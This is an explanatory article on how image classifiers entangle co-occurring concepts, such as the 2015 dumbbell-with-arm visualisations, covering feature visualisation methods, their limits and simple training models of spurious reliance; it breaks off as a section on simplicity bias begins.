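# Entangled concepts in vision networks: how objects that appear together, such as dumbbells and arms, can be learned as nearly one

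## The dumbbell pictures of 2015 and what they can mean

An image classifier is a program that names the object in a photograph, choosing from a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers are neural networks that learn to do this from large collections of labelled photographs. Because objects seldom appear alone in photographs, a network can learn to treat something that usually appears with an object as part of that object, or as evidence for it. The term "concept entanglement" covers several ways this can happen. An early example is the dumbbell with an arm attached.

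The example comes from *Inceptionism*, a post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka on Google's research blog of 18 June 2015. They started from random noise and gradually adjusted the pixels until a trained network classified the result as a chosen object, such as a banana. When they chose "dumbbell", the images showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They had just written that they hoped a network would learn that a fork needs a handle and two to four tines, and that its size, colour and orientation do not matter. By that standard, the network had not learned what a dumbbell is. They guessed at the reason: "Maybe it's never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it."

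The passage is only a few sentences long and leaves out most of what one would need to check the guess, so the explanation should be read as tentative, as the word "maybe" indicates. Mordvintsev and colleagues do not name the network and describe it only as one they designed, though the post's title refers to the Inception family of networks. They do not count how many of the training photographs of dumbbells showed an arm. They also do not report what the network did with a photograph of an arm and no dumbbell, or of a dumbbell lying on the floor.

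### What a classifier computes

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, typically 10 to 30 layers in the networks that the post describes. Each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers in the layer below. A layer's activations for a given image make up its representation of that image, which can be thought of as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. Mordvintsev and colleagues roughly describe how the layers differ. The first may respond to edges and corners, intermediate layers to components such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to whole buildings or trees.

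At the top, the network computes one number for every class on its list. This is the class score, or logit. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write it as a weighted sum:

f_k(x) = w_k1 φ_1(x) + w_k2 φ_2(x) + … + w_kD φ_D(x) + b_k

Here x is the image, φ_j(x) is the activation of unit j in the second-to-last layer, w_kj is the weight of that unit in the score for class k, and b_k is a constant. In the network they examined, D was 2,048. A final step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

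A training program sets the network's weights. It runs a labelled photograph through the network, compares the resulting probabilities with the label, and shifts all the weights slightly to raise the probability of the correct class. It repeats this over millions of examples. The program receives no information about which pixels the label refers to. If the label is "dumbbell" and the photograph shows a gym, a man, his arm and a dumbbell, anything in the frame can serve as evidence for the label.

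### ImageNet and the missing class for arms

The post does not identify the training photographs behind the dumbbell pictures either, but they probably came from ImageNet, the collection researchers usually used to train such networks at the time. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how ImageNet's creators built the version with 1,000 classes. They typed the name of each class and its synonyms into several search engines, in several languages, and then paid online workers to confirm that each photograph showed the object. The instructions encouraged workers to accept a picture regardless of clutter, the number of objects or how much of the object was covered, so a hand around the handle was no reason to reject a picture of a dumbbell.

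The result was 1,281,167 training photographs, between 732 and 1,300 per class, with one label each. The labels are accurate. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test images by hand and found five errors. But the label "dumbbell" means only that there is a dumbbell somewhere in the photograph. For roughly 40% of the training photographs, the creators also collected boxes drawn around the labelled object, for a separate task of locating it. They judged it infeasible to annotate human body parts in a collection of this size.

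ImageNet's official class list, *1000 synsets for Task 2 (same as in ILSVRC2012)*, includes both "dumbbell" and "barbell", the long bar that a lifter holds with two hands. It has no class for arms, hands or other human body parts (the "hip" on the list is a rose hip, and the "ear" is part of a cereal plant). The only classes for people are groom, baseball player and scuba diver. A network trained on this list outputs scores for dumbbells and barbells but not for arms, and no label distinguishes an arm from the object it holds.

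Researchers have since studied the problems with giving each photograph only one label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that more than a fifth of the images contain objects from two or more classes, and that some pairs of classes consistently appear together. For 650 of the 2,156 multi-object images in that study, most annotators chose something other than the labelled object as the main one. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) also argues that a single label can grossly under-represent what an image contains. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) gives the example of the desktop computer, which usually appears with a keyboard, a monitor and a desk, each of which has its own class. In the re-annotation project behind *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), annotators mark both classes when one object is part of another, such as a space bar on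 a keyboard.

All of these counts are limited to the list of 1,000 classes, which doesn't include arms, so a photograph of a weightlifter with one dumbbell counts as containing a single object. Re-annotation can be used to measure how often keyboards appear with monitors, but to learn how often dumbbells appear with arms, someone would have to look for arms in the dumbbell photographs.

### Four claims about dumbbells and arms

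"The network thinks the arm is part of the dumbbell" can make four different claims, which are worth separating because evidence for one is often presented as though it established another.

1. Co-occurrence: in the training photographs, arms and dumbbells appear together more often than chance would give.
2. Reliance: the dumbbell score changes when an arm enters or leaves the picture and everything else stays the same.
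3. Shared representation: the same unit inside the network, or the same direction (a fixed combination of units in a layer), carries both "arm" and "dumbbell".
4. Inseparability: the network contains no internal difference from which one could tell arms and dumbbells apart.

"Entanglement" may refer to any of three claims about the network: reliance, shared representation or inseparability. Co-occurrence, by contrast, is a claim about the photographs.

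The weighted sum above shows how reliance, shared representation and inseparability differ. Suppose that one unit in the second-to-last layer responds to arms and another responds to metal weights. If both have positive weights in the dumbbell score, the network relies on arms, even though the two concepts occupy separate units. If the arm unit has a weight of zero and arms affect the score by no other route, the network does not rely on arms, however many appear in the training photographs. If a single unit instead responds to both arms and metal weights, the two concepts have a shared representation. Even then, some other unit might respond only to skin, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) could use it to tell an arm from a dumbbell. Inseparability is a much stronger claim, because it requires that no such unit or combination of units exists.

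The claims also need different evidence. Showing co-occurrence means counting how often arms appear in photographs of other classes as well as in those of dumbbells, because otherwise there is no chance level to compare with. Neuhaus and colleagues made part of such a count for hummingbirds. A bird feeder is visible in 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds, and a further 15% show part of one. That was enough for several classifiers to answer "hummingbird" when shown a feeder with no bird. If this is any guide, a network can learn to associate an object with a class even when most of the class's photographs don't show that object. The dumbbell pictures can then be explained without supposing, as was suggested in 2015, that the network was never shown a bare dumbbell. I would be surprised if search engines queried for "dumbbell" had returned no catalogue pictures of bare dumbbells.

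Testing whether a network relies on the arm to recognize a dumbbell requires changing the arm, leaving the rest of the image alone, and measuring how the score changes. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, did something close to this for another body part. They added a small amount of random noise to the fingers in photographs of the class "band aid" and reported that this reduced the network's recognition of the class by 41.54%. For "space bar", noise on the surrounding keys reduced it by 46.15%. The literature calls the fingers a spurious feature, meaning something that co-occurs with a class and serves the classifier as evidence for it but is not part of it.

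Neuhaus and colleagues add a further grade: a spurious feature is harmful if it is enough to make a network predict the class when the class object is absent. The supplement to the published version, *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), lists dumbbell among 100 classes with such a feature. For each class, the researchers collected 75 photographs that show the feature but not the object. An earlier search had reported no spurious feature for dumbbell. This is better evidence of a problem with the class than the 2015 pictures are, but the list does not identify the feature, which may not be the arm.

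Testing for shared representation requires looking inside the network. The natural test is to find the units or directions that respond to arms in photographs without dumbbells and compare them with those that respond to dumbbells in photographs without arms. Inseparability is harder to establish because it requires showing that no way to tell the two apart exists in the network's activations. A probe may fail because the probe itself is poor or because it uses activations from the wrong layer, but one probe that reliably distinguishes arms from dumbbells refutes inseparability for that layer.

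The 2015 pictures bear directly only on whether the network relies on arms to recognize dumbbells. They were made by changing pixels to raise the dumbbell score, and arms appeared, which suggests that arm-like pixels raised it. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a later article on the method, presents such images as showing what a network, or part of one, is "looking for". The evidence for reliance is still indirect, because the post gives no score for the same picture with the arm erased. The pictures also contained dumbbells, so they do not show that an arm alone would have been enough for a high dumbbell score. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) later added support with a numerical test that ranked "arms" above the other concepts tried for the dumbbell class.

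We can only infer from the pictures what the training photographs contained. If the network relies on arms to recognize dumbbells, arms were probably common in the dumbbell class. We can infer hardly anything about how the network represents dumbbells and arms internally, because two separate units with positive weights and one shared unit could both lead to a picture of a dumbbell with an arm on it.

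### Why the tie runs mostly one way

Co-occurrence can be much stronger in one direction than the other. Most photographed dumbbells may come with an arm, but few photographed arms come with a dumbbell, because people appear throughout ImageNet. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) annotated faces in the entire collection and found at least one in 17% of the images. In 106 of the 1,000 classes, more than half the images have a face. Faces are an imperfect proxy for arms, since a close-up of a forearm has no face in it, but these figures give some idea of how widely people are spread across the classes.

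Suppose, for illustration, that every class has 1,000 photographs, that 80% of the dumbbell photographs show an arm, and that arms are as common in the other classes as faces are in the collection overall. That gives 800 dumbbell photographs with arms and about 170,000 photographs with arms in the other classes. Although most dumbbell photographs show an arm, only about one in 213 photographs with an arm is a dumbbell photograph. A network that answered "dumbbell" whenever it detected an arm would be wrong nearly every time, and training would penalise those errors.

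An arm can still be useful evidence, but its value depends on the alternative. For two classes of equal size, the sight of an arm multiplies the odds of one against the other by the ratio of the arm's frequency in each:

P(arm | dumbbell) / P(arm | other class)

The face counts can again stand in for arms. Yang and colleagues found faces in 1.69% of bird photographs and 58.90% of clothing photographs. With the assumed 80% for dumbbells, an arm favours "dumbbell" over a typical bird by about 47 to 1, but over a typical garment by only about 1.4 to 1. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how much more common arms are with dumbbells than with other objects. Neuhaus and colleagues describe the same effect when two classes share a feature, such as the jet of water that appears with both fireboats and fountains. The classifier associates the jet with the class in which it appears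 more often, and can then mislabel photographs of the other class as that one.

The presence of an arm does almost nothing to help a network distinguish a dumbbell from a barbell. People lift both, and if arms are equally common in images of each, an arm is not evidence for one class over the other. The arm's pose might help a little, since a barbell usually takes two hands. The two objects also look alike, and *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) places them in one group of similar classes. To the extent that a network does tell them apart, it must be using something other than the arm's presence, most plausibly the length of the bar or the shape of the weights. This is a reason to doubt the strongest reading of the 2015 pictures, that the network has no notion of a dumbbell apart from the arm that holds it.

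## How a class visualisation is made and why the arm appears

The dumbbell pictures are class visualisations, images made to give one class a high score. The procedure resembles training, except that it changes the image instead of the network's weights.

### Climbing the class score

The program works in a loop:

1. It starts from random noise, as in the 2015 post, or from a uniform grey image.
2. It runs the image through the network and reads off the dumbbell score.
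3. It computes the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels. This is a list with one number per pixel value, giving how much the score would change if that value rose slightly.
4. It moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the score.
5. It returns to step 2 and repeats, often hundreds or thousands of times.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the fourth step as

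x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x

where x is the image, f(x) is the score or the activation of any other unit, and η is the step size. With a suitable step size, the loop climbs towards a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve. A different starting image can lead to a different local maximum, and none of them need be the highest-scoring image of all.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, were as far as they knew the first to apply this method to classifiers trained on ImageNet. They looked for the image I that maximises

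S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

Here S_c(I) is the score of class c, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ is a constant that sets the weight of the second term. Their network took pixel values with the average training image subtracted, so the penalty limits how far the picture moves from that average. They started with every value at zero and added the average image back at the end.

They published pictures of twelve classes, including dumbbell, two years before the Google post. Their text does not mention arms or anything else around the dumbbell. They remark only that a single picture captures different aspects of a class's appearance.

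The weighted sum that gives the class score also explains how an arm can get into the picture. The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients:

∂f_k/∂x = w_k1 ∂φ_1/∂x + w_k2 ∂φ_2/∂x + … + w_kD ∂φ_D/∂x

If a unit responds to arms and has a positive weight in the dumbbell score, every step includes a small change that makes the image more arm-like. A patch of noise that faintly resembles a forearm comes to look slightly more like one, which activates the unit more. This repeats at each step, so the program can draw an arm without being instructed to.

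Simonyan and colleagues raised the raw class score rather than the class probability. A program can raise the probability of "dumbbell" by lowering the scores of the other classes, without drawing anything more like a dumbbell. When Simonyan and colleagues tried raising the probability, the results were less visually distinct. *Feature Visualization* also reports better pictures from raw scores, but offers a second possible reason, that the probability is harder to optimise. Using the raw score matters for the arm, because an arm that adds equally to the dumbbell and barbell scores belongs in the picture with the highest dumbbell score, even though it doesn't help the network choose between the two.

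### Why the plain procedure gives noise

Without further constraints, the loop usually produces an image that looks like television static but that the network scores very highly. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 adjustable values. Tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the score, and nothing in the loop favours changes that a person would recognise. *Feature Visualization* traces part of the static to layers that shrink the image by skipping or merging positions, which leaves checkerboard patterns in the gradient, and describes the rest as not fully understood. It relates the static to adversarial examples, which are images altered in ways that people barely notice but that change the network's answer.

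The penalty of Simonyan and colleagues discourages extreme pixel values but doesn't relate a pixel to its neighbours, and it sometimes achieves little. In *Visualising CNNs*, from the documentation of the software library torchbearer, a reimplementation produced shapes that only partly resemble a lemon and a cup, and the results were highly sensitive to the settings. Mordvintsev and colleagues also found that the plain procedure does not work very well, so they required the image to have statistics similar to those of natural images, such as correlation between neighbouring pixels.

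*Feature Visualization* groups the remedies for static into three families. Frequency penalties reduce the static directly, by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or blurring the image at every step, but they also remove real edges. Transformation robustness shifts, rotates and rescales the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes accumulate. The article used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to five degrees and size changes of up to 5%, over 2,560 steps. Learned priors use a second model, trained on real images, to keep the picture realistic.

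Researchers still use these remedies. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies the random transformations when visualising directions in a layer. *SALVE* (2025) combines them with penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels to visualise features found by a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that represents activations with a few active features.

The article also describes another way to compute each step, which adjusts wave patterns of various widths instead of individual pixels and treats colours separately. This too seems to reduce the static. But *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that earlier methods rarely gave interpretable pictures for networks larger and newer than those of the mid-2010s. A bare-looking or garbled picture from a modern network may therefore be due more to the method's limits than to the network's.

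A separate weakness is that the loop normally returns one picture, while a class can look many ways. *Feature Visualization* makes several pictures at once and adds a diversity term to the objective:

C = − Σ_a Σ_(b≠a) cos(G_a, G_b)

G_a is a table that records which of a layer's pattern detectors are active in the same places in picture a, and the cosine measures how similar two such tables are. Maximising C together with the activation makes the pictures differ more from one another. In one example, a unit seemed from a single picture to respond to the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. Some pictures in the diverse set had no eyes, and real photographs then showed that the unit responds mostly to fur texture, and even to a spoon of similar colour and texture.

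The same technique could show whether a picture needs an arm to get a high dumbbell score. If some pictures in a diverse set scored nearly as high without one, the arm would be unnecessary. But according to the article, the pressure to make the pictures differ can itself introduce unrelated things, such as eyes, so an object that appears in only one picture would need checking. Neuhaus and colleagues instead split the class into components and visualise each one separately.

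Changing the network can also make the pictures clearer. In adversarial training, a program slightly alters each photograph to increase the network's error, then trains the network to give the correct label anyway. The score becomes less sensitive to faint pixel patterns, so raising it requires large, coherent changes to the image, such as drawing a shape. This is probably why pictures from such networks are clearer. Visualisations usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does, but *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two ranges were closer in an adversarially trained version of the network ResNet-50, and that for some units a photograph produced slightly higher activation than the visualisations.

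Adversarial training does not discourage a network from relying on arms, because it penalises reliance on changes that are hard to see, and an arm is large and visible. A visualisation from an adversarially trained network might show the arm more clearly than one from a standard network.

### A toy score with a dumbbell and an arm

A small example shows how much one can infer from the arm. Let d be the amount of dumbbell in the image and a the amount of arm, each between 0 and 1, and let

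score = 2d + a

A dumbbell alone scores 2, an arm alone scores 1, and the two together score 3, the maximum. If the network labels an image "dumbbell" whenever the score exceeds 1.5, the dumbbell alone gets that label but the arm alone doesn't. The highest-scoring image still includes an arm because the optimisation loop keeps increasing the score after it passes 1.5.

Other rules lead to the same best image:

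| Rule for the score | Dumbbell and arm | Dumbbell alone | Arm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2d + a | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2d + d × a | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| d + 2a | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 × d × a | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Under the second rule, an arm raises the score only when a dumbbell is present. Under the third, the network classifies an arm alone as a dumbbell and fails to recognise a dumbbell alone. The last rule requires the arm. A viewer can't tell from the highest-scoring picture alone which rule produced it. Adding an arm to that image raises the score, which is evidence that the network relies on arms, but the picture doesn't show whether the arm is necessary or whether it would be enough by itself.

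The picture also cannot show that the network is unable to separate dumbbells from arms. All four rules take d and a as separate inputs, so a network that used any of them would represent dumbbells and arms differently internally and still produce a picture with both.

A missing arm proves little either. Take the first rule again, and suppose that the constraint subtracts 1.5 for each object in the image. Drawing the dumbbell gains 2 and costs 1.5, so it goes in. Drawing the arm gains 1 and costs 1.5, so it stays out, although an arm added to a real photograph would still raise the score by 1. Or suppose that the score can't rise above 2:

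score = the smaller of 2 and 2d + a

A complete dumbbell now reaches the maximum score without an arm, so the gradient does not favour adding one and the visualisation may never show it. The network still relies on arms, but only when the dumbbell is hard to see. In a photograph where half of the dumbbell is hidden (d = 0.5), an arm would raise the score from 1 to 2.

### When the constraint draws the arm

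When a visualisation uses a learned prior, the arm may come from the prior instead of the classifier. A common learned prior is a generator, a second network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image. The program adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels, so every candidate looks roughly like a photograph. If the generator learned from photographs in which dumbbells usually appear with arms, it may be almost unable to produce a dumbbell without one.

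In the toy example, if the classifier ignores arms, the score is 2d. If the generator can also produce only images in which a = d, the highest-scoring image has d = 1 and therefore a = 1. It contains an arm even though the arm adds nothing to the score.

*Feature Visualization* acknowledges this problem and ranks the methods by how strongly they constrain the picture. Stronger constraints give more realistic pictures but also more misleading correlations. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, likewise say that a key drawback of generators is that one cannot tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study. To check whether an arm comes from the network, one could repeat the search with a generator trained on photographs without people, or with a weak constraint and no generator.

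The starting image can have the same effect. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends visualisation to features inside diffusion models, which generate images. Its method starts from an image already steered towards the feature, then changes a compressed version of that image to increase the feature's activation. An object in the final picture may therefore have already been in the starting image.

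This objection probably applies less to the 2015 dumbbells. The only constraint Mordvintsev and colleagues describe is that neighbouring pixels should be correlated, which contains no information about arms. They give it as an example, though, and *Feature Visualization* notes that their work that year also explored Gaussian mixture models, which are simple statistical models fitted to data, as priors for class pictures. A model fitted to small patches could supply colours and textures but probably not a weightlifter's arm. The 2015 post doesn't describe its prior in enough detail to show whether it contributed to the arms.

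### The case against trusting the pictures

Geirhos and colleagues raise a more general doubt: a network may process a visualisation so differently from a photograph that the one is a poor guide to the other. They began by building networks in which this is true by design. In an Inception-V1 network, they took a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and trained a small classifier E to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a visualisation. They then wired up a new unit:

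A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F + kE − k)

where k is a large constant. For a photograph, E is 1, the first term is zero and A equals F. For a visualisation, E is 0, the second term is zero and A equals D. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, while its visualisation shows a doughnut. With such circuits on all the class scores, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A variant made the visualisation show the Mona Lisa. By a second method, which needs no classifier, they gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation, and the accuracy did not change at all. Both methods also worked on the adversarially trained ResNet-50, so clearer pictures are no protection.

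Geirhos and colleagues ran an experiment on an ordinary Inception-V1, which is relevant to the dumbbell pictures because nobody has suggested that the network behind them was tampered with. They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations of each with the 2017 recipe, and compared the activations in every layer with those that photographs of the same class produce. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is the typical value for two photographs of the same class and 0 for two photographs of different classes. The similarity was near 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where photographs of cats resembled visualisations of cats about as little as they resembled photographs of aeroplanes. It rose in the last third.

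A reviewer asked whether this was only because visualisations are unusual images. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other collections of photographs, one of them showing objects that ImageNet lacks. Through most of the network, photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled each other much more than visualisations resembled photographs.

They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. For the question about arms, the experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It covers one network, one recipe and ten classes, and the similarity rises in the late layers, where units respond to object parts and whole objects. The earlier layers could process a drawn arm differently from a photographed one, and both could still activate the same arm unit in the late layers. But the experiment doesn't show that this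 happens, so even if a drawn arm raises the score, we need separate evidence that a photographed arm does too.

Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of what the toy table shows. If all we know about a neural network's function is where it reaches its maximum and minimum, and its values there, no method can guarantee a better estimate for a new image than the value halfway between the two. No method can even guarantee to tell whether the new value lies closer to the maximum or the minimum. This remains true for simple weighted sums of two or more inputs, such as 2d + a and d + 2a. Both are highest with both objects and lowest with neither, but an arm alone gives a value closer to the minimum under the first rule and closer to the maximum under the second.

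Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns the worst case. It rules out only a guarantee that people will guess correctly about a network. People may still often guess correctly about the networks that training produces, and experiments show that they do better than chance. In a preliminary analysis of 84 units, Geirhos and colleagues found that people understood a unit better when its gradient changed direction less over the first steps of the climb. They advise using visualisations for exploring, not for confirming, and always combining them with other evidence.

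One limitation they admit closely resembles the dumbbell problem. A unit might respond only to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A visualisation of that unit showing realistic cows on grass would pass their similarity check, because photographs of cows on grass activate the same units. Because the check compares visualisations with photographs, it cannot detect a correlation that the photographs share.

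The same limitation applies to the most promising of the newer methods. Görgün and colleagues start from real reference images rather than pushing a score as high as possible. For each of a layer's pattern detectors, they sort the activations from the reference images and those from the generated image, then adjust the generated image's pixels to bring the two lists closer together. In their tests on a ResNet-50, the network assigned 99.9% of the resulting pictures to the intended class, against 21.3% for pictures made with the older wave-pattern method. The older method raises the class score directly, so its low figure suggests that a picture can have a raised score for its own class and even higher scores for others. Görgün and colleagues blame irrelevant features in the pictures.

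CLIP, a separate model trained on images with text, also classified the pictures. It recognised 66.6% of the new pictures, 6.7% of the older ones and 69.1% of real ImageNet photographs. In a study, 58 people rated the new pictures higher and described them more accurately.

These tests measure how recognisable the pictures are, and a picture of a dumbbell in a muscular hand is very recognisable. The reference images for a class are a random selection of its training photographs. If most of those show an arm, matching their activations will tend to reproduce the arm, whether or not the dumbbell score depends on it. Görgün and colleagues recognise this problem for units inside the network, where matching would bring in the grass behind an animal. They therefore weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit under study, and they also tried the weighting on class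 scores. How well this works for arms would depend on the accuracy of those estimates. The older pictures have one advantage for the dumbbell question, because an arm in them is less likely to have come directly from the photographs.

### Looking at the highest-scoring photographs instead

A simpler alternative is to sort real photographs by their dumbbell score and look at the top ones. These are easy to read and show how the network responds to real images. *Feature Visualization* nevertheless favours synthetic pictures for finding causes, arguing that optimisation separates what drives a unit from what merely accompanies it. For example, if most photographs of dumbbells contain an arm, most of the top-scoring ones probably will too, even if the network ignores arms.

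Two experiments tested whether people benefit from this supposed advantage. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants reference images for a group of units inside Inception-V1 and asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with real photographs. They were also faster and more confident with photographs, and experts did no better than lay people.

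This task favours photographs, however. A participant who mistakes a detector of dog faces for a detector of dog eyes will usually still choose the right picture, since the two appear together. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit, made two copies, and covered a different square of each. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, so they needed to know which part of the image mattered.

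Participants were right 60% of the time with no reference images, and about 67% of the time with either synthetic pictures or real photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore found no evidence that synthetic pictures give people a better grasp of causes than photographs do. They tested units in the middle of the network, so the result does not necessarily apply to class scores such as the one for dumbbells. It is still a reason for caution when a synthetic picture seems to show clearly what the network responds to.

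Photographs can also mislead. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a network can be built whose top-scoring photographs hide what a unit usually responds to, and that their theorem extends to a handful of top examples. But a collection of photographs also includes examples below the top. If bare dumbbells scored as high as held ones, that would show that the network does not need the arm for a high score, which no single synthetic picture can show.

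An even more direct test would be to cover the arm with a square and measure how the dumbbell score changes. Zimmermann and colleagues used covered squares to set questions for people, but they determined the correct answers by measuring the network's activations. Measuring the dumbbell score in the same way would test whether the network relies on the arm, without anyone having to interpret a picture. However, the hand is wrapped around the handle, so a square large enough to hide the hand also hides part of the dumbbell.

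## Why training ties together things that appear together

If nearly every training photograph of a dumbbell also shows an arm, many different sets of weights give almost the same training error, so the labels do little to determine how much of the dumbbell score should come from the arm. The three cases below use a model with two inputs and invented numbers to show what happens then.

Let x_d be the strength of the dumbbell signal in an image and x_a the strength of the arm signal. The model's score is

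score = w_d x_d + w_a x_a

Both weights start at zero. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The error is the average squared difference between the score and a target.

### Case 1: the arm is always there

Suppose every training photograph shows either both objects or neither. When both are present, x_d is 1 and x_a is 3, perhaps because the arm takes up more of the picture. Otherwise both are 0. The target is 1 for photographs with the pair and 0 for the rest, so the error is zero whenever

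w_d + 3w_a = 1

Using only the dumbbell (w_d = 1, w_a = 0) satisfies this, as does using only the arm (w_d = 0, w_a = 1/3) or any of infinitely many mixtures of the two. More photographs of the same kind can't narrow the choice.

Gradient descent nevertheless ends at one particular pair of weights, w_d = 0.1 and w_a = 0.3. Each step changes a weight in proportion to its input, so the arm's weight grows three times as fast as the dumbbell's. With these weights, a dumbbell without an arm would score 0.1, and an arm without a dumbbell would score 0.3 × 3 = 0.9.

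The arm's signal is three times as strong as the dumbbell's but contributes nine times as much, because a stronger signal makes its weight grow faster and is then multiplied by that larger weight. If the two signals were equally strong, each object would contribute half.

### Case 2: the arm is nearly always there

Now suppose that each object sometimes appears without the other, and that the target is x_d, the dumbbell input. The correct weights are then 1 for the dumbbell and 0 for the arm. Both inputs are standardised (shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1), and r is their correlation. If each object appears in half the photographs, a correlation of 0.95 means that one photograph in 40 shows only one of the two objects.

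It is easier to follow the sum and the difference of the two weights than the weights themselves. Both should end at 1. The average squared error is

error = ½(1 + r)(1 − sum)² + ½(1 − r)(1 − difference)²

and with small steps, gradient descent gives

sum = 1 − e^(−(1 + r)t)

difference = 1 − e^(−(1 − r)t)

where t is training time in suitable units. The sum approaches its correct value at a rate proportional to 1 + r and the difference at a rate proportional to 1 − r. At r = 0.95 these are 1.95 and 0.05, so the difference is 39 times slower.

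| Training time t | Dumbbell weight | Arm weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.003 |
| 60 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00006 |

By t = 2, training has removed 98% of the error, but the arm still has nearly as much weight as the dumbbell. Stopping training when the error looks small therefore leaves most of the reliance on the arm in place. Only photographs that show one object without the other can correct this reliance, and adding more of them speeds up the correction by lowering r.

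Training programs often add a ridge penalty, also known as weight decay, to discourage large weights. It adds λ(w_d² + w_a²) to the error, where λ sets its strength. The weights then settle where

sum = (1 + r) / (1 + r + λ)

difference = (1 − r) / (1 − r + λ)

With λ = 0.05, the sum of the two weights is 0.975, almost unchanged, but their difference is only 0.5. The dumbbell's weight is about 0.74 and the arm's about 0.24, and further training will not change them. The penalty leads to sharing because it is half as large for two weights of 0.5 as for a single weight of 1.

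*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves a general version of this for linear models with many inputs. They measure reliance on the spurious feature by keeping it, replacing the main object with an unrelated one, and calculating how closely the output still follows the original label. In the example above, this measure would be the arm's weight times the correlation, or about 0.23. Without a penalty, the measure's expected value is zero.

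They also prove that the penalty giving the lowest error on new data of the same kind leaves some of this reliance. A developer who chooses the penalty by testing on held-out photographs, as is common, would therefore tend to get a model that still relies on the arm. Removing the penalty may not end the reliance either. Bombari and Mondelli show that a simple network, with a random first layer that training doesn't change, behaves like a linear model with a penalty whose strength depends on the number of parameters.

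### Case 3: the dumbbell is hard to see

So far the model has had a perfect reading of the dumbbell. In a photograph, though, a hand covers the handle, and the weights may be small or blurred. Suppose that x_d is the true dumbbell signal plus an independent error with variance v. The model has to estimate the true signal, and r is now the correlation between that signal and the arm. With unlimited data and no penalty, the best weights are

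w_d = (1 − r²) / (1 − r² + v)

w_a = rv / (1 − r² + v)

When the correlation r is 0.95 and the error variance v is 0.1, the best weights are 0.49 for the dumbbell and 0.48 for the arm. At this correlation, an error with a tenth of the signal's variance is enough to give the arm almost as much weight as the dumbbell. At r = 0.5, with the same error, the arm's best weight would be only 0.06.

Using the arm as a cue reduces the average squared error from 0.091 to 0.049 on photographs like those used in training. If arms and dumbbells later appear independently of each other, the same weights give an error of 0.51, more than five times the error of a model that ignores the arm, which stays at 0.091.

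### When reliance on the arm is a mistake

In Case 3 the arm is real evidence, and a classifier that ignored it would do worse on photographs like those used in training. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines shortcut bias as a network's reliance on a feature minus the reliance of the best possible classifier for the same data, so only the excess counts as a mistake. The penalised model in Case 2 makes this mistake, since the arm adds no information once the dumbbell is known. The definition doesn't settle Case 1, because every way of dividing the score between the two objects works equally well on the training photographs.

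A user may have a different standard. Someone who wants to find dumbbells on a warehouse shelf needs a classifier that works without arms, and all three models could fail at this. In Case 3 the training worked correctly for the photographs it used, and the mistake was to use those photographs for this purpose. Mordvintsev and colleagues had another standard in 2015, when they hoped that a network would learn what an object essentially is. By that standard, learning the arm as part of a dumbbell is a mistake in every case, even if it improves accuracy.

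Researchers haven't agreed on which of these standards to use, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. A report of "shortcut learning" may therefore describe either an error in learning or a sensible response to unhelpful data, and readers have to check the numbers to tell which.

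### Simplicity bias

A deep network has to detect both dumbbells and arms from pixels, and one may need a more complicated computation than the other. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find networks that use the simpler features.

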